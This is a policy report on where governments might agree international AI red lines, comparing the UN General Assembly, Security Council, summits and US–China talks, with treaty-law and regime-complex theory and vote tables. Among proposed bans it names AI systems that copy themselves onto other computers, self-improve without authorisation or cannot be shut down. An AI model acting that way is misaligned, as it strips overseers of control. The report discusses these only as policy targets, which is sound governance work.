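# Choosing where to press for international AI red lines: the United Nations, summits and bilateral talks

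## What AI red lines are and which bodies could adopt them

An AI red line is an agreed ban on a use of artificial intelligence, or on a behaviour or capability of an AI system. Proposals include bans on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves onto other computers without permission. A company can set red lines for its own products, and a parliament for its own country. An international red line is one that several governments accept together, on the reasoning that a dangerous model from one country can do harm in any other.

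No world authority for AI exists, so a proposal has to go to a forum, meaning any body, meeting series or channel in which states can adopt a common text. The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states, while the G7 consists of seven rich democracies. The United States and China, which have most of the capacity to build frontier models (the most advanced AI systems at any given time), also talk bilaterally. A forum's membership, its decision rules and the kinds of text it can produce all affect what happens to a proposal.

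### Limits on use and limits on systems

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public campaign that began in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its organisers give examples of both but endorse none in particular. They write that scientists and diplomats have to work out the exact wording together.

Limits on use restrict what people and organisations do with AI. The campaign's examples are handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, social scoring, mass surveillance, passing an AI off as a human, generating child sexual abuse material, manipulating minors, and swaying whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

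Limits on systems concern what an AI system may do, or be able to do, no matter who uses it. Examples are the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

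The two kinds of red line differ in who must comply and how compliance could be checked. A government can keep AI out of its nuclear launch decisions by giving orders to its own armed forces, and no developer needs to change a model. A ban on systems that can help build a biological weapon applies to the developer, possibly long before anyone misuses the model, and it works only if somebody tests for the capability and has settled how much help is too much. Even the campaign's own lists blur the distinction. They include superhuman persuasion as a use, but the ban would apply only to systems more skilled than human experts, so someone would have to measure the skill first.

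Governments have already given some backing to limits on how AI is used. The US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. All member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Neither is a treaty. For limits on systems, the campaign relies more on scientists' statements and company promises. At the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, leading developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

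### The Global Call and its deadline

The campaign went public on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's 80th session. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley coordinated the launch, according to iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI 'Red Lines' by 2026*. More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed at the start, and by mid-2026 more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

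The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The call does not specify what kind of agreement they want. iHLS described the goal as a binding political agreement, which is nearly a contradiction because diplomats usually call an agreement political when it is not binding. The organisers' own timetable is much more modest. Under it, 2026 would end with either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which the ministers of willing states launch treaty negotiations. In either case, the enforceable agreement would come later.

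The proposed treaty would have three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could check compliance. Governments will probably find verification harder to accept than the prohibitions themselves, because it means letting outsiders examine models that companies and armed forces guard closely.

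Since the launch, the organisers have worked mainly through meetings. They report contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. UNESCO's civil-society network on AI ethics now has a subgroup on red lines. The organisers say the same six areas came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The finding is useful for drafting red lines, but it is weak evidence of governments' views. People who attend a workshop on red lines have usually accepted most of the premise, and it is easier to name an area of risk than to agree on exactly what to prohibit within it. The campaign's list of official participants includes Britain, India, Brazil and Japan, among others, but not the US or Chinese government.

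Barring a surprise in the last weeks of 2026, states will miss the deadline, and the main texts of the autumn show how far they are from meeting it. On 21 September, twenty-two leaders backed a Finnish–Norwegian appeal, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing of models before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. The appeal does not prohibit anything or specify any thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among its backers at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

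Nine governments, including Britain and France, and nine AI companies signed a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), on 9 November. It covers evaluation methods, incident reporting and channels for whistleblowers. Its closest provision to a red line is a commitment by developers to put in place ways of shutting down models within their control. This resembles the campaign's shutdown example, but the declaration does not prohibit systems that lack this safeguard.

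On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (allAfrica, 2026). He wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, made the call about five weeks before the campaign's deadline for an enforceable agreement. The framework he proposed would be softer than that, with a target of late 2027.

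At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### From an oral understanding to a treaty

The public learned of the autumn's only new limit involving both leading AI powers through spoken remarks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the rule in two ways, first as applying to "any military decisions" and then as requiring that "no major military operation" start without a human. In the Chinese state agency's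 version, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions.

An oral agreement can bind states as firmly as a treaty if they intend it to, according to a guide to treaty terms from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. But the intention and the content are hard to prove. Without a common text, outsiders cannot tell which of Bessent's two versions is right, what counts as major, or whether either leader meant to take on a legal duty. In practice, such an understanding binds each leader only to what they are willing to confirm later.

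The weakest kind of written text is a statement by the chair or hosts of a meeting, who issue it on their own authority and don't need the participating states to agree to it. The Bridgetown summit ended with such a statement. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called it a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

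A political declaration goes further, because states endorse it themselves. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as a generally non-binding instrument that sets out principles and may have political or moral force. A government that breaks one faces embarrassment but not a lawsuit. Governments still hesitate to join. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 endorsed a set of non-binding principles, and the United States and China both declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*.

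General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations too, and a vote there does not oblige any state to ban anything. But the Assembly can use a resolution to start a process, in particular by issuing a negotiating mandate, which instructs a body to draft a specified kind of text by a set deadline. The Security Council has a stronger power, because the UN Charter requires all member states to carry out its decisions.

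A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Negotiators settle the text, governments sign it, and most must then ratify it. Ratification is one of the formal acts by which a state consents to be bound, according to the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. The treaty binds only the states that have consented, and only once it enters into force. A protocol is usually a treaty attached to an older one, and states ratify it separately. Treaties and protocols are the binding instruments. One on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

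An instrument's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes declarations and memoranda of understanding among the names that binding instruments can carry. In the Paris text, the signatories "commit" to many things without creating a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on the subject, and in June Fife (2026) presented it with five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements. According to the legal research centre ICLRC, these conclusions are meant to help states tell binding and non-binding agreements apart, without turning one into the other. A drafter who wants a red line to be legally binding should say so in the text.

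### Consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, one objecting state can stop a decision. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if no one does, the decision is adopted without a vote. States use this rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially inhumane arms. In November 2026, seven parties proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. Most countries favoured work towards a treaty. The parties nevertheless agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The advantage of consensus is that when a text is adopted, the states best placed to wreck it have not objected to it.

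The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto. Each state has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting, and important ones need two thirds. An outvoted state is still not bound, because the result is either a recommendation or a treaty that it can decline to ratify. As the campaign argues, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear weapons ban of 2017 show that middle powers can produce binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join. These treaties offer less support for a ban on dangerous frontier models, since the states that stayed outside would be the ones where companies build them.

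A few governments can also write a text without a common decision and invite others to sign it, as Finland and Norway did. Other governments can't block the text, but they don't have to join it.

### The forums compared

AI came to the UN through several different bodies, which is one reason there are so many forums. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said that a report to the Human Rights Council raised autonomous weapons in 2013, talks under the weapons convention followed in 2014, UNESCO turned to AI ethics in 2021, and the Security Council took up AI after the others. The newest forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Outside the UN, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI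 chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Strongest text possible | Next meeting, or latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority; two thirds on important questions | Resolution; can also adopt a treaty text for states to ratify | In session until September 2027 |
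| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Nine votes and no veto | Decision binding on all UN members | Meets all year |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | No vote | Co-chairs' summary | May 2027, New York |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Consensus | Protocol, binding on states that ratify it | Talks on autonomous weapons run to 2028 |
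| AI summit series | States the host invites | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Political declaration | Latest: February 2026, New Delhi |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Consensus | Political declaration | French presidency ends 31 December 2026 |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Political declaration | British presidency in 2027 |
| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | Bilateral treaty | Latest leaders' meeting: 19 November 2026, Shenzhen |

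## What to ask of a forum before choosing it

The choice of forum depends partly on its members and voting rule, which are easy to look up. It also depends on how the forum has treated similar proposals, and whether the governments that would have to change their behaviour take it seriously. Four criteria cover most of this: legitimacy, speed, great-power buy-in and the risk of a dead end. Legal force, verification and access for non-governmental groups also matter. Each can be put as a question and answered from the public record.

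| Criterion | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Who has a seat and a vote, and do outsiders accept the result? | Membership list; who wrote the first draft; later endorsements or rival texts from non-members |
| Speed | How many months from proposal to adopted text, and how many more until it takes effect? | Dates of the forum's recent texts; number of ratifications required |
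| Great-power buy-in | Do the states that must change their conduct take part and consent? | Rank of their delegates; votes, signatures and ratifications |
| Dead-end risk | Who can block a text, and has anyone done so? | Decision rule; past objections; the negotiating mandate, if there is one |
| Legal force | Would the text create duties, and how exact would they be? | The forum's earlier texts |
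| Verification | Who would check compliance, and what could they inspect? | Inspection or reporting powers that members have already accepted |
| Access | Can campaigners and scientists speak and submit wording? | Accreditation rules; published submissions |

Speed needs two measurements, time to adoption and time to entry into force, because a treaty adopted quickly can take effect slowly. Canada invited governments to negotiate the Mine Ban Treaty in October 1996. They adopted it eleven months later, and it entered into force in March 1999. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Its drafters required 44 named states, including the great powers, to ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

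Attendance is weak evidence that a government is willing to agree, since its delegation may have no instructions to agree to anything. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part in July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance at working level. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. A forum can also fail to lead to an agreement even if no one blocks it. The Dialogue produces only a co-chairs' summary, and its mandate covers just one more session.

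Verification is the hardest test for limits on systems. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel of forty experts, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. A forum that banned a dangerous capability without improving this access would be relying on the developers' word.

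No forum does well on all seven questions. This is partly chance, but political scientists have also found reasons why a forum that does well on one question tends to do worse on another.

### Overlapping forums with no referee

In this literature, a regime is a set of international rules together with the institution that looks after them. In 2004, Raustiala and Victor coined the term "regime complex" in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* for several partly overlapping regimes, none of which ranks above the others. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. Five international regimes governed parts of it, including the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

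International forums have no settled hierarchy, which Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, consider the central feature of such complexity. Some texts, including the UN Charter, do claim priority, but states and courts can contest such claims. A decision in one forum does not automatically extend to the next, so governments look for the forum that suits them best. Negotiators try to avoid open contradictions by adopting broad wording, and its practical meaning emerges only when states apply it.

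According to *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2007), governments resolve conflicts between rules when they want roughly the same thing, but when they disagree, they block attempts at clarification and each follows the rule or interpretation it prefers. For example, if one body required human "control" over AI in nuclear command and another only human "involvement", a government that wanted more automation could cite the second text and claim to be observing the red line. A campaign that collects declarations from several forums can create this problem if nobody keeps the wording the same.

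In an essay for the same collection, Daniel Drezner objected that complexity mostly helps great powers, which have the lawyers to follow every negotiation and the means to set up new forums when they dislike the old ones. Henning and Pratt (2021) add that regime complexes differ a good deal in whether states can substitute one forum for another. Anyone planning to move a proposal between forums should therefore check that the second would accept it.

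### Forum shopping and regime shifting

Forum shopping means taking a case to whichever body will probably give the most favourable decision. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could bring a trade complaint either to a regional body or to the World Trade Organization. He argues that they consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as the ruling itself. A regional precedent affects only some of a country's trade relations, while a global one affects them all. A precedent may help the complainant to sue others later, or help others to sue the complainant. Some governments would rather set no precedent.

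The same calculation could apply to red lines. A government might accept a definition of human control in a bilateral text with one rival but oppose the same words in the General Assembly, where every other state could cite them against it. The comparison is loose, because Busch wrote about legal disputes and most AI forums produce texts that nobody can enforce. Christina Davis, another contributor to Alter and Meunier's collection, also suggests that states can choose between forums less often than scholars imagine. If no existing forum is suitable, a government could try to change an institution or create a new one, which Jupille and Snidal, in *The Choice of International Institutions*, regard as more demanding and riskier than using an existing one.

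Regime shifting takes longer and is more ambitious. Helfer (2004), in *Regime Shifting*, used the term for moving rule-making to a friendlier forum to change the rules in the original one. He studied TRIPS, the 1994 agreement that made strong patent protection a condition of World Trade Organization membership. Developing countries had seats in those negotiations, but the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Canada kept them out of key drafting sessions.

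Helfer's later essay for Alter and Meunier describes how the developing countries then took the issue to bodies on health, food and biodiversity, where officials were more sympathetic and campaigners had better access. There they tested proposals and adopted wording that conflicted with TRIPS. They then returned to the trade organisation as a coalition of more than fifty states and presented their demands as an effort to reconcile inconsistent rules. In 2001 the organisation's members declared that states could and should interpret TRIPS in a way that supported access to medicines.

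Drezner thought the victory short-lived. The United States obstructed the declaration's implementation and wrote stricter patent rules into its bilateral trade agreements, and the charity Oxfam concluded in 2006 that little had changed. Helfer could point to a later amendment of TRIPS that favoured poor countries facing health emergencies, so the campaign did achieve some legal change. But the stronger side could shift forums too. For red lines, the difficult part is getting the wording of a text from UNESCO or the Human Rights Council accepted where the United States and China negotiate. Unless its sponsors have a plan for that, the text changes little about frontier AI.

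### Broad membership and demanding rules

Large memberships help legitimacy, but they make it harder to agree on demanding rules. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, gave the standard account of what "demanding" means. It measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and argued that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties require little of them. Deeper agreements increase the temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. A red line against something no government plans to do would attract many signatures and high compliance, but it would change very little unless a government's plans later changed.

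In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three scholars suggested softening the trade-off by having the most committed states write the rules first and admit others gradually, as their preferences move closer to the founders'. If everyone joins at the start, the reluctant members help to set the standard. Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off arises only if all members must adopt the same policy. If each can take on a different level of commitment, the group can grow without weakening any member's commitments.

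Gilligan's reply is less useful for the ban itself, because a red line is meant to be the same for every state. It could help with verification, where states that host large computing clusters might accept inspections and others might only report. Starting with the most committed governments has the same weakness for AI as it did for the landmine and nuclear ban treaties, because most of those governments do not govern countries where companies train frontier models.

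In a 1980 study of fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, Arild Underdal described the "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, when all the important parties have to agree and each judges a measure purely on its merits, the group can go only as far as its least enthusiastic member will accept. This is because any party can refuse a text that it likes less than having no text. A consensus rule therefore lets one sceptical government control the content of a red line as well as whether it is adopted.

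The main objection to the second condition is that diplomats seldom judge a measure purely on its merits. They offer money or technology, or link the text to another dispute, and a reluctant government may then accept more than it wanted. So it makes sense to ask whether a forum's members have anything to trade, since those in a body with a narrow technical mandate often don't, while two heads of government can bargain over almost everything.

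Broad membership also changes what gets discussed. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva Dialogue. In those submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things like skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. A sponsor who brings a prohibition to a universal forum can expect to be asked what countries without advanced AI will get in return.

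### Binding law and softer texts

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), explained why governments often avoid binding instruments even when they support the aim. In their scheme, law is hard when the obligation is binding, the wording is precise, and a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. Such law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts a government's freedom in circumstances it can't foresee. Softer texts reduce these drawbacks and let states learn as they go. They sometimes lead to a treaty later, though Abbott and Snidal think they can also be the better final result.

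Their scheme is a better way to judge a forum than asking only whether its texts are binding. A treaty against "unacceptable" AI systems, with no definition and no inspector, would be binding but still quite soft. A voluntary text with exact thresholds and outside testing could constrain developers more. AI changes quickly, which is a reason to prefer soft agreements, but a single violation of a red line could do very great damage, which is a reason to prefer hard ones.

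Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack objected in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that non-binding texts do not always prepare the way for binding ones. When powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, they can use a non-binding text to undermine a binding rule. A government that opposes a ban on dangerous capabilities could, for instance, point to a declaration on safety testing and say that the problem is already being dealt with. The organisers of a declaration can guard against this by including the next step and a date for it in the text.

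### Two countries with ninety per cent

The best-known case for small groups is *Minilateralism*, Moisés Naím's 2009 article in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that talks among nearly 200 countries kept failing, and that many global problems come mostly from a few countries. He therefore wanted governments to bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem, which he put at around twenty for several issues. He expected the excluded countries to complain, and answered that a working agreement among a few could later be extended to others.

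Judged by computing power, an agreement on AI seems to need only two countries, the United States and China. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster, so a limit on such training that both governments enforced would cover most of the known places where it could happen. No forum other than bilateral talks could achieve as much with so few signatures. This is a strong argument for including both countries in an agreement, but a weaker one for excluding the others.

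Limiting talks to a few parties also doesn't remove disagreement. Underdal's law applies to two parties as it does to twenty, and the less willing of the two sets the limit. Alter and Meunier find that small groups can build trust and take more risks together, but they are describing officials who meet repeatedly, sometimes over whole careers. They also warn that such groups can fall into groupthink and miss what happens outside. Meanwhile, the United States and China have each been gathering their own partners. By July 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division.

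The 75% and 15% figures show where known machines are located, not who controls them. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work. Some of the remaining 10% may therefore also be under US or Chinese authority. The count excludes clusters that governments keep secret.

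The figures also don't measure what each country can do with AI. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. China had about a third of the models but 15% of the computing power. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House select committee on China, said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to human-level AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different Chinese strength, the use of cheap open models across factories, logistics and robotics. An American negotiator who relied on the shares of computing power would overestimate how much China needs a deal.

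Other countries have leverage that the shares don't reflect. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The panel lists both among the suppliers with at least 80% of the world market for their step of production. If verification relied on tracking chips, governments outside the pair would have to cooperate.

A US–China ban also could not bind a criminal group or a third state that had stolen a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies the weights has the model without owning the cluster that trained it, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The ban could, however, require companies to guard the weights better.

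Open-weight release has the same effect as theft, because anyone can download the weights. The panel notes that users can then remove the safeguards, and that the developer can neither monitor misuse nor intervene. American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between the two governments could prevent many dangerous releases. But it could not recall weights that people in many countries had already downloaded, and enforcement would then depend on those countries' governments.

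Finally, the figures don't show where harm falls. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means to withstand or repair the damage. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Yet 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, according to UN Trade and Development figures that the panel cites. Under a two-power deal, many of these governments would be asked to police a ban they had no say in writing. After TRIPS, developing countries in a similar position spent a decade trying to weaken the rules.

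## The UN General Assembly and Security Council

Every government that a US–China deal would leave out has a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can also act quickly. Mexico and five other countries submitted a resolution on AI in nuclear command on 16 October 2025, and the Assembly adopted it 46 days later. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. A red line can therefore pass the Assembly without binding the governments it is mainly aimed at.

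### How a draft becomes a resolution

Only governments can table a draft, so campaigners first need a state to sponsor the text and gather support for it. The first sponsors of the nuclear-command draft were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, according to the UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). None of them has nuclear weapons. A sponsor needs enough diplomats to negotiate for weeks, and it helps if the governments it has to persuade don't see it as a rival's ally.

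The sponsor then chooses a committee. The Assembly has six main committees, and every member state sits on all of them. The First deals with disarmament and international security, the Second with economics and development, and the Third with human rights and social questions. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions belongs in the First, and a ban on social scoring would fit the Third. No committee is an obvious fit for limits on AI systems themselves. A civilian model that copies itself is not a weapon, but a sponsor could present it to the First Committee as a threat to international security.

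A sponsor can also skip the committees and take a draft straight to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, as the United States and China both did in 2024. The plenary can take up a draft at any point in the session, whereas the First Committee works in October and early November, and a sponsor who misses it waits almost a year. Anyone who wants a vote on red lines before September 2027 will probably have to use the plenary.

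Most of the bargaining takes place in informal consultations, where the sponsors go through the draft with other delegations and change wording to win votes. Egypt's delegate, in a UN transcript, thanked Mexico for its leadership on the nuclear-command text and praised how it had consulted others. A safety text will probably meet suspicion at this stage. Renata Dwan, who worked on the negotiations for the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had done. She now sees more agreement on managing risks, but a sponsor should still be ready to answer that question.

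Other governments can add their names as co-sponsors until the committee acts. Just before the decision, the committee's secretary displays the list on a screen, and delegations missing from it can press a button to join, as another UN transcript shows. Undecided governments can see from a long list that they wouldn't be alone in supporting the draft.

The committee adopts a draft without a vote unless a delegation asks for one. Any delegation can request a recorded vote on all or part of the text. In autumn 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 drafts, only 14 of them without a vote, and delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of them, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A separate vote on a paragraph lets a government support a resolution while formally rejecting part of it, which in a text on red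 lines may be the sentence containing the ban.

The plenary then votes again, and the result seldom changes much. The nuclear-command text passed the committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the plenary by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. News reports often confuse the two stages. In November 2026, the headline of Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* said the Assembly had adopted a Russian resolution on AI. Only the Second Committee had approved it, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* correctly noted that the plenary would consider it in December.

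If a resolution would cost money, the UN Secretariat attaches a statement of the budget implications, and the Fifth Committee, which handles the UN's finances, examines the sum before the plenary votes. A resolution that only states a principle costs almost nothing, but one that sets up negotiations requires money for interpreters, documents and staff. Opponents who have lost on the substance can then object again on grounds of cost.

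### What a resolution can start

An African proposal on international tax cooperation is the strongest example of the Assembly using its powers. The Second Committee approved it in 2024 with 125 votes and a budget statement attached, according to the UN's *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The resolution set up a committee to negotiate a framework convention on tax by 2027. This is a full negotiating mandate, and a sponsor of AI red lines could copy its structure.

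The Assembly can also call a treaty conference, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty, or create an expert body, as it did in 2025 with the scientific panel on AI. The mildest option is to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The first resolution on military AI, in 2024, requested a report that would catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the Assembly responded by arranging informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could share their views on the report. Those meetings have no mandate to draft anything. A sponsor who accepts a report as the first step should try to specify the second step in the same resolution.

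General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, even when they use strong verbs. The nuclear-command text "demands" that states keep human control, but that word has no more legal force than "invites". The Assembly also can't make a government attend the talks it sets up. Nor can it give inspectors access to a company's models without the cooperation of the government of the country where the company works.

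### The AI resolutions from 2024 to 2026

| Date and stage | Subject | Led by | For–against–abstaining | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, plenary | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | No vote | None |
| July 2024, plenary | Capacity-building | China | No vote | None |
| November 2024, First Committee | Military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |
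| December 2025, plenary | Military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025, plenary | AI in nuclear command | Mexico | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| November 2026, Second Committee | Support for the UN's AI panel and dialogue | Russia | 79–57–42 or 47 | 57 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan |

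The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 are the only texts in the table that nobody opposed. Topky.sk's *Valné zhromaždenie OSN prijalo rezolúciu o AI*, which draws on an Associated Press report, says that 123 countries joined the American initiative in March and that the United States supported the Chinese text in July. Vedomosti reports that 140 countries backed the Chinese text. Both resolutions concern civilian AI and are mostly about access, trust and development. One sentence in the American text comes close to a red line. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, but does not name any such system.

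States found it harder to agree on military AI. Only Russia and North Korea opposed the 2024 text in committee. By 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi had joined them, although the number of states in favour barely changed.

Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against the nuclear-command resolution, but China, India and Pakistan did not. The United States voted against it, although an American president had agreed with Xi Jinping a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The administration had changed since then, and the resolution also covers more than that decision. It demands human control and oversight over whole "command, control and communications systems", which include the networks that carry warnings and orders. A government that wants AI to sort through satellite data might fear that this wording would be used against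 it.

The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) may also have lost the resolution votes. It begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, which ties a rule about AI to the much older dispute over disarmament. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, considers the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A sponsor that needs nuclear powers' votes could try a text that deals only with AI.

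India returned to the subject in the First Committee in October 2026. Its representative said the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). No vote count for a follow-up resolution appears to have been reported.

The most divided vote was on a Russian draft that contains no prohibition. It supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, affirms a central UN role in discussing AI and does not cover military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)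 gives 47.

Several of the objections had little to do with AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before discussions there had begun. Zambia abstained because it saw no secured funding to help poorer countries take part in the next Global Dialogue. Russia's sponsorship probably mattered too, since Russia had few co-sponsors and poor relations with most of the states that opposed the draft. The 57 votes don't show opposition to UN work on AI in general.

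No draft setting out AI red lines appears to have come before the Assembly in this session, although the Global Call's organisers had planned for a 2026 resolution welcoming them. The closest was a resolution on autonomous weapons, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's support

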